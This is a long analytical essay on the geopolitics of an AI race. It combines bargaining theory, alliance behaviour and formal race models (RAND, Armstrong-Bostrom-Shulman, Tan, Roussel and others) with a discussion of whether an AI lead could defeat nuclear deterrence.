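Fear of a broken promise also influences what states fight for. Dan Reiter, a political scientist at Emory University, argues in a summary of his book *How Wars End* (2009) on the website Rorotoko that a state normally looks for a way out of a war as costs rise and its prospects worsen. But if it expects the enemy to break any settlement and attack again, it may fight on despite them and try to defeat the enemy completely. It can then annex the country, occupy it or replace its government so that the enemy can no longer break a deal.

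Suppose two sides are fighting over a prize worth 100. One side can get 60 in a settlement, but would lose everything if the enemy later broke it. If it fights to the end, it has a 60% chance of winning the whole prize but loses 20 in the fighting either way, so fighting is worth 40 on average. It should settle only if it thinks the settlement has at least a two-thirds chance of lasting, since two-thirds of 60 is 40.

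Churchill's reasoning in May 1940 was similar, though Britain was then the weaker side. He expected Hitler to demand the British navy and colonies as part of any peace, which would have left Britain unable to defend itself against Germany. He therefore preferred to fight on, even with poor odds.

Wagner's *Bargaining and War* (2000) starts from the observation that nearly all wars end because both sides agree to stop, even though they could keep fighting. According to a summary on adambrown.info, he follows Clausewitz in distinguishing absolute war, which aims to disarm or destroy the enemy, from the limited wars that states usually fight while still bargaining.

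Reiter's own count is compatible with this. According to Slantchev's review of the book, Reiter classes about a quarter of the wars between 1815 and 1992 as absolute, including those in which the victor imposed a new government. Slantchev asks why most wars stay limited if destroying the enemy is the only sure cure for distrust. Reiter answers that a state may stop short of that because it loses hope of winning, fears a steep rise in costs, captures territory that makes the enemy less dangerous, or finds a third party to guarantee the peace. Slantchev objects that states should be able to foresee those costs, divide the territory or find a guarantor without fighting first. His objection weakens the theory but suggests that rivals in AI could look for such arrangements before a crisis.

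Reiter himself warns against treating total victory as a general solution. In Iraq and Afghanistan, the victors went on to face costly insurgencies. The United States distrusted the Soviet Union for decades but relied on deterrence rather than seeking total victory.

### What leaders in AI might demand, and offer

An AI leader that fears being overtaken has similar reasons to distrust a partial deal. If its rivals agreed to limit how fast they develop AI, the leader would find it hard to verify that they were complying, and a few months of cheating might erase its lead. It may conclude that it would be safe only if everyone else stopped developing AI completely.

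If a halt applies only to the followers, the leader's systems keep improving while theirs stand still, so they become less able to resist the next demand. They may see an open-ended halt as permanent subordination, even if the leader intends it as a safety measure. The Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, met with similar suspicion. The followers would give up much less under a halt that also bound the leader.

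Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed an "entente" strategy in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). A coalition of democracies would gain a clear lead in powerful AI, even if only temporarily, by securing its supply chain, expanding quickly and denying its adversaries chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use the lead to achieve military superiority, while offering the benefits of AI to a growing group of countries in return for their help in promoting democracy. This would isolate the remaining adversaries until they were better off giving up the competition and taking the benefits than opposing a superior force.

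Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, recommended a similar sequence in *Situational Awareness* (2024). The United States would offer China a deal once it was clear that America would win the race to superintelligence. China would accept rules on safety and on the spread of the technology, and the United States would share the peaceful benefits and guarantee not to interfere in China's affairs.

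Neither offer is strictly a total demand, since both leave the rival something of value. Aschenbrenner's guarantee of non-interference would matter a great deal to the Chinese leadership if it held. Amodei's terms threaten an authoritarian government more, because the coalition exists partly to promote democracy. Haun's argument suggests that rulers resist terms that endanger their regime.

Aschenbrenner's timing gives China a reason to yield, since a rival with little chance of winning gains nothing by fighting. But the American guarantee would also be least believable then, because China could do little if Washington broke it. China could also attack before the offer came, as the declining side does in the earlier example of a sudden shift in power, while its odds are still even. Amodei's plan faces the same danger during the years when the coalition is building its lead. Shared benefits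 would help only if the rival could keep them. The leader can cut off access to an AI service overnight, whereas a factory or a stock of medicines stays with the country that receives it.

Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, criticised the entente plan on different grounds in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He argued that nobody knows how to control AI as powerful as the coalition would be racing to build, so nobody would win the race. If he is right, the two sides are bargaining over AI that neither could safely control, and both have a reason to stop even if they do not trust each other's intentions.

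CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*, by Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, questions whether the United States needs to demand much at all. They hold that nuclear deterrence keeps the country secure, that a Chinese bid for AI dominance is no threat to its existence, and that the world will have several centres of power. A gap in AI would matter only if it grew large enough to endanger the American homeland. They favour investment at home, trade and fewer military commitments, a policy they call restraint. (The word here has a wider sense than a leader's policy of not threatening its rivals' survival.)

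Lonergan and Jensen also point out that pressure can hurt the side applying it. China controls 98% of the world's gallium supply and processes 90% of its rare earth minerals, and in a recent trade dispute it imposed export controls on critical minerals before withdrawing them. Their argument is strong for leads of the present size. But they assume that nuclear deterrence will keep working, which makes the argument weaker against the possibility that worries Amodei and Aschenbrenner.

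### Three situations that people call a power vacuum

A power vacuum exists when no actor has the power or the will to check others in some territory or field. In arguments about AI, the phrase can refer to very different events.

People who oppose a one-sided pause usually object that a leader who stopped developing AI would leave room for others. If the gap were six or seven months, a follower that kept its pace would match the halted leader within a year. Catching up would probably take longer, because the follower would have less to copy as it got closer and nothing to copy once it drew level. A pause therefore gives away less than the measured gap suggests, though a long one would still give up the lead.

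A rival might also collapse, leaving its territory, allies and technology in dispute. A total demand can cause this by destroying a government's authority without putting anything in its place, as happened in Iraq after 2003. In a country with advanced AI and nuclear weapons, it might be unclear who controlled the warheads, the data centres or the trained models. Neighbours and rival factions would have reason to seize them first. A leader seeking safety could end up less safe than when it faced a hostile but functioning government.

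Finally, a leader might have no rival able to check it. Order need not break down, and the leader might even impose more of it, but no other state could stop it from changing its terms. Other states would depend on its goodwill, its domestic laws and courts, and whoever came to power there next. A promise by the present government would give them little protection against its successors.

The fear that others will overtake a leader that pauses is a reason to stay ahead, but the fear of a leader no rival can check is a reason to limit how far ahead anyone gets. A warning about "a vacuum" can therefore seem to support either policy unless the writer says which kind of vacuum they mean.

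### How third states would respond

Most governments are neither the leader nor its main challenger. Political scientists say they can balance, by arming or allying against the strongest or most threatening state, or bandwagon, by joining it. Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that states free to choose tend to join the weaker side, because the stronger side threatens them more. Stephen Walt refined this in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), arguing that states balance against threats, which depend on nearness, offensive weapons and apparent intentions as well as total power. He found balancing much more common than bandwagoning in the Middle East between 1955 and 1979, but expected weak states without available allies to be more inclined to bandwagon.

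Others have qualified this prediction. Randall Schweller, in *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994), observed that states often join the stronger side to share in its gains, even when nobody threatens them. William Wohlforth argued in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999) that once one state is far enough ahead, others don't try to balance against it because they would lose too much.

A simple example shows how quickly the choice could change. Suppose the leader has 40 units of power, its main rival has 25, and five middle powers have 7 each. If three middle powers join the rival, the alliance outweighs the leader by 46 to 40. If only two join, it falls just short at 39. A middle power that expects fewer than two others to join gains nothing by taking the risk, even if all five would prefer a balance. If the leader grows to 65 while the others stand still, all of them together have only 60,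 and siding with the leader looks safer. (Real power does not add up so neatly.)

For AI, this suggests that resistance should be strongest while the outcome is still open, and should fade if a lead starts to look permanent. In Walt's account, the leader's behaviour would also matter. Distance offers little protection from a cyberattack, so a leader in AI could alarm governments on other continents in a way that a large army would not. Amodei's offer of shared benefits is meant to persuade states to join before fear leads them to balance against the leader.

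Alex Amadori and colleagues argue in *Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development* (2025) that middle powers can neither compete in the AI race nor stop it by acting alone. A middle power that sides with a superpower has to hope that its patron wins without a devastating war, keeps the AI under control, and then respects its ally's sovereignty. Such an ally has much the same problem as a defeated rival, since neither can make the leader keep its promises.

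Middle powers have more to bargain with when they act together. CSIS notes that firms in Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Germany and Japan have expertise in making advanced chips that the United States cannot easily reproduce, and that the Gulf states' investment funds are putting large sums into AI companies. Lonergan and Jensen expect states, funds and firms to form looser partnerships around the need for this expertise and capital, cutting across the older military alliances. A country in several such partnerships could avoid choosing a side for some time, but its influence depends on the leader continuing to need its machines or money. It can therefore bargain more effectively now for guaranteed access to AI models or a say in safety rules than it could once the leader had found substitutes.

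## Mathematical models of the race

Bargaining models, which predict whether rivals will fight over a coming shift in power, take the shift as given. Race models describe how hard each side will push to bring it about, and how much safety it will give up to get there first. Most race models assume that hurrying raises the chance of a disaster that would hurt everyone, such as losing control of a powerful AI.

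### A race between two equal countries

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for RAND by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two countries that each choose a pace of development. The baseline pace is cautious, and the accelerated pace puts less effort into reducing risks. The country that builds AGI first receives A, the value of building and using it, and the other receives B, the value of adopting AGI built by another country. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls below one half, to x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the harm from misuse, loss of control and war between great powers.

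Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3. If both countries are cautious, each can expect the average of 100 and 20, which is 60. A country that accelerates alone has a 70% chance of getting 100 and a 30% chance of getting 20, so it can expect 76 before subtracting the cost of accelerating.

| This country | Its rival | Average result if c is 10 | Average result if c is 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Cautious | 60 | 60 |
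| Accelerates | Cautious | 66 | 51 |
| Cautious | Accelerates | 34 | 19 |
| Accelerates | Accelerates | 50 | 35 |

When the cost is 10, each country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does. It gets 66 instead of 60 if the rival does not accelerate, and 50 instead of 34 if the rival does. Both countries therefore accelerate and get 50 each, although each would have got 60 if neither had accelerated. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The result is also a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither country can gain by changing its choice alone.

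When the cost is 25, a country with a cautious rival gets 60 by staying cautious and 51 by accelerating, so mutual caution is now a Nash equilibrium. Mutual acceleration is also an equilibrium, because a country that stayed cautious while its rival accelerated would get 19 instead of 35. This makes it a coordination game, in which both countries prefer mutual caution but each will be cautious only if it expects the other to be.

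In general, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. This product is what a country gains by accelerating alone, before subtracting the cost c. It multiplies the extra chance of coming first by the difference in payoff between coming first and coming second. Here it is 0.2 × 80 = 16, which is between the two costs in the table.

### What coming first is worth

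The first-mover advantage in this model is A − B, so the total value of AGI matters less than how unevenly the two countries share it. Abraham and colleagues cite an estimate that AI could be worth $17.1 trillion to $25.6 trillion a year to the world. That value alone is not a reason to race, because a country that comes second could still collect much of its share by adopting what the first one built.

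If a follower can copy the leader's AI within months, as Chinese companies have often done, B may be close to A. With B at 70 instead of 20, a country that accelerates alone gains only 0.2 × 30 = 6, so a cost of 10 is enough to make mutual caution stable. If the lead were decisive and the winner could dominate the loser permanently, A might rise to 150 and B fall to 5. Accelerating alone would then gain a country 0.2 × 145 = 29, and a cost of 25 would no longer keep it from racing against a cautious rival.

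A country's beliefs about the prize therefore affect its behavior, even if they are wrong. If a government announces that the winner of the AI race will take everything, it tells its rival that A − B is large, which gives the rival more reason to accelerate.

Mutual acceleration is always stable in this model because of the assumption that both countries incur c if either accelerates, even if the cautious one wins. Once its rival is racing, a country cannot avoid c by being cautious. If a cautious winner could avoid c, caution would be the better choice even against a racing rival once c rose above about 53 in the example. The model is therefore too pessimistic if most of the danger comes from the AI that wins.

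### Racing over many rounds

Countries revise their plans as research goes on, so Abraham and colleagues also let the game run for many rounds. In each round, there is a probability p that nobody builds AGI. If nobody does, both countries collect interim returns, such as revenue from better models, and choose again. The game ends when one of them builds AGI.

If the countries knew which round would be the last, neither would have a reason to hold back in it. Each would expect the other to race then, so neither would hold back in the round before, and so on back to the start. Without a known end, each can threaten to punish the other for racing. Under a strategy called a grim trigger, both hold back until one races, and then both race in every later round.

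If c is 10, and assuming for now that there are no interim returns, a country that keeps the deal expects 60. One that breaks it expects 66 if AGI arrives in that round, but only 50 if it does not, because both countries then race. A country gains by breaking the deal only if the chance of AGI arriving in that round is above 62.5%. The threat of a race can therefore sustain caution in what would otherwise be a prisoner's dilemma.

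A round represents the time a rival needs to notice cheating and respond. Rivals could remain cautious while AGI was unlikely to arrive within that time, but caution would be harder to sustain as AGI drew near. Faster detection would help, which is why Abraham and colleagues stress ways to verify what each country is doing.

The deal is harder to sustain if accelerating also brings returns before AGI arrives. Suppose it earns a country 1 extra in every round until then. The deal still holds if AGI has a 20% chance of arriving each round, but it fails at 10%, because a longer race gives the countries more rounds to collect the extra earnings. Over a long race, caution is stable only if it earns both countries more before AGI arrives than mutual acceleration does. That condition may be hard to meet, since better models have so far brought in more revenue.

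### How a head start affects the leader's caution

The countries in the RAND model start level, so it cannot show the effect of a lead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) lets one team start ahead and every team choose exactly how careful to be.

Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ. It then picks a safety level between 0 and 1, which is subtracted from its capability to give its score. The highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working as intended and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team therefore does not mind who wins when e is 0, and considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

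Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader picks safety level s, the follower can draw level only by cutting its own safety to s − Δ. Winning that way would be worth s − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. The two are equal when s = Δ/e. So the leader can choose a safety level up to Δ/e, with a maximum of 1, before the follower would find it worthwhile to cut its safety and overtake.

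With an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.2 allows the leader a safety level of 40%, a lead of 0.4 allows 80%, and a lead of 0.5 allows complete safety. With an enmity of 1, the leader needs twice the lead for the same level of safety. In this model the head start is valuable because it lets the leader take precautions without losing the race.

The number of teams and what they know also matter. The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to three cases. The larger μ is, the more differences in capability matter relative to what a team can gain by cutting corners.

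| Case | Chance of disaster if no team knows any capability, even its own | If each team knows only its own | If every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, because no team can discover that it is weak or that the race is close. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take risks, but a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When every team knows every team's capability, the leader takes risks whenever the second team is close behind. Public knowledge can therefore be safer or more dangerous than private knowledge, depending on how hostile the teams are and how much capability matters.

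Adding teams usually raises the danger, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case, the winner of a large field is likely to be very capable and has little need to cut corners.

### Luck, and knowledge of the gap

In Armstrong's model, the team with the highest score always wins. In real research, a weaker team may get lucky and find the right idea first. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) includes this luck in its model through "decisiveness", which is how reliably a performance lead produces victory and is separate from the value of winning. At a decisiveness of 1, a state ahead by 0.5 in performance has a 62% chance of winning. At 10, its chance is over 99%.

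More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then greatly increases the chance of winning. When states learn how far apart they are, they compete less if the gap is large but may cut safety drastically if it is small. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is safer than private knowledge except when decisiveness is high. This qualifies Armstrong's warning about information, which assumed the extreme case of a race without luck.

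Their main historical example is the atomic bomb. Albert Einstein later wrote that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail to build one. He had wrongly believed that the race might be close. In AI, information about rivals' capabilities is somewhere between public and private, because rivals can test only the models that others release.

### When a follower gambles

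In Armstrong's public-information case, the leader takes just enough risk to stay ahead, so a follower never gets the chance to do harm. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models knowledge as growing over time, partly by chance, so a follower may catch up. In each period, a state can wait until it understands the technology better or use it now. If it acts now, it can choose a more powerful version, which is more likely to win the race but also more likely to cause a shared disaster.

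The follower's behaviour depends on how hostile the rivals are and how far behind it is. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the follower has little chance of winning even if it cuts corners, it does not use the risky technology unless it catches up, so the race is safer while the gap remains. If the rivals are very hostile and the follower is close enough to have a real chance, it uses the risky technology even while behind. Catching up then reduces the danger, because the follower can compete without taking such large risks.

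The worst position is thus to be close behind a hated rival. A follower that gambles may also push the leader to take more risk. The result assumes that the follower can use an unsafe version of its AI before the leader is ready, which Armstrong's model rules out.

In this model, making a powerful version of the technology somewhat safer can increase the total risk, because a state that would have rejected it may decide to use it. The risk can keep rising until the technology is safe enough to outweigh this effect.

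### Whether a decisive prize is a reason to cooperate

Those who want the United States to race for superintelligence usually argue that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept that premise in *The Manhattan Trap* but argue that it makes racing irrational. They also assume that governments are well informed and care above all about survival.

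In their account, a state would have to survive three dangers to benefit from winning. The first is an attack by rivals who see the project as a threat to their existence. A state could avoid this danger only if its rivals failed to grasp what was at stake, did not know about the project or believed they could win the race themselves. The second is loss of control. AI strong enough to defeat a great power's army would also threaten the state that built it, and a race leaves less time to learn how to control the AI. The third is that whoever controlled the AI inside the winning country might become too powerful for courts or elections to restrain, which could end democracy in the United States if it won.

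Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers mutual restraint and races only because it expects the other to race. The coordination game in the RAND model has the same structure. War and loss of control increase the shared cost c, while the threat to democracy reduces A, the value of winning.

But Katzke and Futerman's premise also increases A − B, the reason to race. Suppose victory is worth 100, defeat is worth 0, and a state that races against a cautious rival has a 70% chance of winning if the race does not end in ruin. Two cautious states can each expect 50. If ruin is also worth 0, racing alone is better than mutual caution unless the chance of ruin exceeds about 29%. If ruin is worth −100, the threshold is about 12%. A decisive prize is therefore not enough to determine which game the states are in. Their conclusion also depends on judging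 that racing is very dangerous, or that ruin is much worse than subordination to a rival.

They also expect that states could verify restraint, because a superintelligence project would look different from civilian AI and be outside the ordinary economy. That seems doubtful while frontier research runs in the same data centres that serve paying customers.

### When the size of the disaster makes no difference

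Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a more pessimistic conclusion using real options theory, which studies when to make an irreversible investment. Waiting normally has value because the investor learns more before committing. Tan argues that this value disappears if a rival is about to act and the rival's failure would ruin everyone.

Suppose AGI is worth V to the first of two states to deploy it and nothing to the other. Deployment costs 10. It has an 80% chance of success and otherwise causes a disaster in which each state loses 100. Deploying first is then worth 0.8V − 20 − 10, and coming second is worth −20. The expected disaster loss of 20 appears in both sums, so it cancels out. Deploying first beats coming second whenever V is above 12.5, but it yields a positive return only when V is above 37.5. Tan calls the range between these values the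 suicide region, where states deploy even though they expect to lose by it.

If the disaster would cause a loss of 200, the upper limit rises to 62.5 while the lower one stays at 12.5. A worse disaster therefore widens the range of values in which states act against their own interest. The effect is stronger if each state thinks its own AI is the safer one. If a state puts its chance of success at 80% and its rival's at 60%, letting the rival go first adds 20 to its expected loss. In this example, that makes deployment attractive at any value of V, so the states that most fear a disaster have the strongest motive to hurry.

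Disaster fails to deter deployment in Tan's model only because the model assumes that a rival will deploy. With V at 25, deploying first is worth −10 and coming second is worth −20, but each state would get 0 if both could rely on each other to wait. In Abraham and colleagues' model, disaster also fails to deter a state once its rival has accelerated, because both remaining options then include the cost c. The models differ in whether states still have a choice before trust breaks down.

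Sharing the prize would also close the suicide region. In the example with a disaster cost of 100, the region disappears if the follower is sure to receive at least 40% of the value of AGI. Tan also proposes that developers post a large deposit, which they would lose if they deployed an AI without independent safety certification. Removing the region completely would require a deposit of twice the cost of the disaster, which Tan accepts is impossible in practice. A smaller deposit would still narrow the region.

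### When self-interest favours a pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not passed peer review, uses a similar contest to argue that a moratorium on superintelligence can serve each state's own interest. Its model has the advantage of covering both unequal rivals and disasters worse than defeat.

Each state chooses to race or to pause. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance of disaster. Roussel and colleagues base this figure on surveys of AI researchers. A safe win is worth 1, and each state loses C in a disaster. The value of a safe defeat depends on the winner's advantage, which runs from 0, when losing is as good as winning, to 1, when the loser gets nothing. Luck also affects the outcome, so the weaker state sometimes wins.

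The next table gives the smallest disaster cost at which a state would rather pause, calculated from their formulas with a winner's advantage of 1 and the moderate level of luck from one of their examples. "Always" means the state pauses however small the cost.

| Size of the lead | Leader pauses if follower pauses | Leader pauses if follower races | Follower pauses if leader pauses | Follower pauses if leader races |
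|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.2 | Always | 0.7 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| 0.4 | Always | Always | 2.1 | 4.6 |

Both states race when neither has a lead and the cost is below 0.8. Between 0.8 and 2.2 they are in a coordination game, and above 2.2 each pauses whatever the other does. As the lead grows, the leader becomes more willing to pause and the follower less willing. At a lead of 0.4 and a cost of 1.5, the leader pauses and the follower races, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion".

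Their optimistic conclusion depends on assuming that only the winner's choice affects the chance of disaster. A state that pauses and still wins avoids the disaster, so caution can be worthwhile even when the rival races, which is never the case in the RAND and Tan models.

The word "moratorium" also overstates what the formulas model. If both states pause, one of them still ends up with superintelligence, and it is certain to be safe. The formulas therefore describe a careful race better than a permanent ban, under which neither state would get superintelligence. A follower might prefer a ban to a careful race it expected to lose.

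Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are coming to see losing control as worse than they previously did, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the creation of national AI safety institutes. These show growing concern, but not whether a government values avoiding disaster 0.8 or 2.2 times as much as victory.

### Sabotage and side payments

In most of these models, a follower can only race or give up. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND study, allows the United States and China to sabotage each other. In the single-round version, cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but each country does better by choosing sabotage no matter what the other does, so both sabotage. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which the temptation is to harm the rival's progress rather than speed up one's own.

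Root then adds repeated play, pre-emptive strikes and "wonder weapons" that come from AGI breakthroughs, and each makes the rivalry less stable. In Abraham and colleagues' model, by contrast, repeated play helps to sustain caution. The results probably differ because the threat of later punishment is a weak deterrent if a breakthrough might leave the victim unable to punish anyone. Cooperation becomes possible when Root includes dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and the spread of AGI to others, which give the two countries a common interest in preventing others from getting the technology.

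*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a deal in which the follower agrees to stay out of the race for one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology while checking that they do not build weapons. The deal can hold without outside enforcement because each side loses future benefits if it cheats.

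When the rewards of dominance are high, the pact works only if the gap between the rivals is neither too small nor too large. A plausible explanation is that a leader barely ahead has few discoveries to offer, and its follower is close enough to win, while a leader far ahead has little reason to share. If so, a leader that wants its rival to show restraint should make the offer while the rival is still close enough for a deal to be worthwhile.

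### Whether a larger lead makes the race safer

In most of these models, a larger lead makes it easier for the leader to be cautious. The leader can take more precautions in Armstrong's model and finds a pause more attractive in Roussel's. Tan reaches a similar conclusion if reliable monitoring shows that the follower cannot deploy AGI for a long time, because the leader can then ignore the pressure to go first. The main exception comes from Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, who find that a follower that gambles may push the leader into taking more risk.

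The follower's behavior depends on whether it still has a chance of winning. In Roussel's model, the follower becomes more willing to race as it falls behind, and in Tan's, it may deploy an unsafe AI if it learns that it is about to lose. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the follower gambles when it is moderately far behind and enmity is high, but gives up when it is too far behind.

However, the danger a follower creates by gambling depends on its chance of winning. In Roussel's model with a disaster cost of 1.5 and no lead, the chance of disaster is 15% if both states race and zero if they trust each other enough to pause. At a lead of 0.2, the leader pauses but the follower races. The follower then has about a 44% chance of winning, so the chance of disaster is 44% of 15%, or nearly 7%. It falls to about 3% at a lead of 0.4 and about 0.2% at a lead of 1, where the follower almost never wins.

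In this example, a small lead is safer than a close race without trust but more dangerous than a close race with trust. Only a large lead makes the danger negligible. A competitor that starts level with its rival and tries to pull far ahead has to pass through the range of smaller leads in which the rival gambles. Along the way, it could lose an existing agreement to pause.

The calculation also keeps the prize fixed while the lead grows. A state that seeks a decisive advantage usually wants both a longer head start and a larger reward for winning, which have opposite effects on its rival. At a lead of 0.4, Roussel's follower joins a pause only if the disaster cost is at least 2.1. If the winner's advantage were 0.5 instead of 1, that threshold would fall to about 0.5. A leader could therefore keep its head start and still make its rival more careful by making defeat less damaging.

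All these results need caution because each model leaves out something important. Abraham and colleagues and Tan assume equally capable rivals. Armstrong, Emery-Xu and Roussel allow for differences in capability but assume that rivals place the same values on victory, defeat and disaster. A government that expects to be overthrown if it loses may take risks that an elected government would refuse. Abraham and colleagues also leave out private information and races among more than two players. Apart from *The IAEA Solution*, the formal models barely address side payments, although Tan treats a shared prize as a possible remedy.

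Allowing players to attack each other could reverse the models' conclusion about large leads. Armstrong, Emery-Xu, Tan and Roussel leave attack out of the players' choices, and Abraham and colleagues count war only as part of the shared cost. In their models, a follower far behind is harmless because it can no longer win. But a real follower with missiles or skilled hackers could still damage the leader's data centres, and would have more reason to do so as its chance of winning disappeared.

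## Whether a lead could defeat nuclear deterrence, and whether rivals would attack first

An AI lead over a nuclear-armed rival would be decisive only if it removed the threat of retaliation. Specialists disagree about whether AI could do this and whether a rival that feared losing its deterrent would attack first.

### How AI might defeat deterrence

An attacker could escape retaliation by disabling the other side's nuclear weapons before launch, which strategists call a disarming strike, or by shooting them down in flight. Neither works today against a large and dispersed force, because submarines hide in the ocean, mobile launchers move on land, and existing missile defences could stop only a small attack.

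Aschenbrenner argued in *Situational Awareness* that superintelligence would undermine nuclear deterrence by squeezing decades of military research into a few years. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, autonomous machines could disable them, and missile defence could improve greatly. He compared a lead of one to three years in superintelligence to the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang similarly warned that a state that alone had superintelligence could neutralise its rivals' nuclear forces and dictate terms.

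These arguments depend on very fast technical progress. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think a century's worth of technological progress in a decade is likely if companies keep scaling up AI without an agreement to slow down. If only one country made that leap, its rivals would face weapons they hadn't had time to study. The comparison with Iraq is less convincing, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons. A state that lost a few cities to nuclear retaliation could not call the war a success, as the coalition could after losing a few hundred soldiers.

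### Why nobody could be sure that a first strike would work

James Fearon, whose bargaining theory explains why shifts in power can cause war, doubts that AI will produce such a shift. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, he argues that AGI would do so only if it gave its owner either a reliable disarming strike or a nearly perfect defence. He expects neither, even from superintelligence.

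The main obstacle to a disarming strike is complexity. The attacker has to destroy every submarine, mobile launcher and bomber (some of which may be in the air), and any hidden weapons, at about the same time. Thousands of sensors, missiles, computer programs and people must all perform as planned. The attacker can test many of the parts but never the whole operation. Engineers can find and correct faults in a national air traffic system, which is also very complex, because it runs every day.

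Suppose a strike takes 1,000 steps and fails if any one of them fails. If each step is 99.9% reliable and failures are independent, the strike succeeds only 37% of the time. At 99.99% reliability, it succeeds 90% of the time, which still leaves one chance in ten of retaliation. A real plan would have backups, so it could survive some failures, but one mistaken assumption could make many steps fail at once. Fearon doubts that AGI could even estimate the odds, since nobody would have real data to check the estimate against.

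In *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), RAND researcher Edward Geist examines sensor fusion, which combines readings from many instruments into a single picture of where the targets are. Fearon reports that Geist argues from theoretical computer science that this task may be beyond any computer, even a quantum one, and that the defender can make it harder still by adding decoys. That would not rule out finding the targets, because problems that computers cannot solve exactly often have good approximate solutions. But an approximate solution might miss a submarine, which can destroy many cities by itself.

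The target would also adapt. If AI became good at breaking into the networks that control nuclear weapons, the owner could air-gap those networks more rigorously, isolating them from all others. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, they could move to large inland lakes. A commander could choose between plans by tossing a coin, and no AI could predict the result without information it has no way to get. A cyberattack on command systems would probably paralyse a nuclear force only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. Fearon concedes that he has no answer to an AI that could control the minds of generals, but he points out that the victim might then have more serious problems than nuclear deterrence.

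In *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?*, a 2025 article in Foreign Affairs, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani doubt that AI would let a state find, disable or intercept a rival's nuclear weapons reliably enough to risk an attack. They also warn that fear of such a breakthrough could lead states to build more weapons and keep them readier to fire.

### Missile defence, and a strike combined with a defence

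Fearon considers a perfect defence even less likely than a perfect strike. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and decoys can overwhelm a defence cheaply. Nuclear weapons can also be delivered without missiles. Russia is developing a long-range, nuclear-powered torpedo, partly because it worries about American missile defences.

His argument is weaker against an attacker that combines a strike with a defence, because then neither has to be perfect. Suppose the target has 300 warheads. If the strike destroys 90% of them and the defence stops 90% of the rest, three get through on average. If both figures rise to 99%, there is about a 97% chance that none gets through. The attacker would still need a much better strike and a much better defence than anyone has now. The defence would also have to cover every route, because any warheads that survive the strike and take an uncovered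 route will get through.

Fearon accepts that AGI might weaken existing deterrents, and that states would then take costly and perhaps dangerous steps to restore them. Those steps could be slow, since a new submarine takes years to build. If a leader could turn better AI into working weapons within months, its rivals might be vulnerable until they caught up. But the leader would face delays too, since it would have to build factories, produce the weapons and train people to use them. The target has the easier task, because it needs only a few of its nuclear weapons to survive an attack.

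The sceptics are therefore probably right that a lead in AI would not defeat the deterrent of a country with varied and well-hidden forces, unless AI transforms manufacturing as quickly as research. Their case is weaker for a country whose few weapons sit in known places. Fearon mainly discusses invasion and military coercion, but he expects AGI to do more harm by helping individuals and small groups make biological or chemical weapons, and by making propaganda more effective at destroying trust within a society.

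### Crises as auctions in risk

Fearon writes that before nuclear weapons, a conflict between great powers was like a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually won. Nuclear weapons turn it into an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the issue can win even if its army is weaker. North Korea has a tiny economy and about 7% of the population of the United States, but its nuclear weapons make it fairly safe from invasion.

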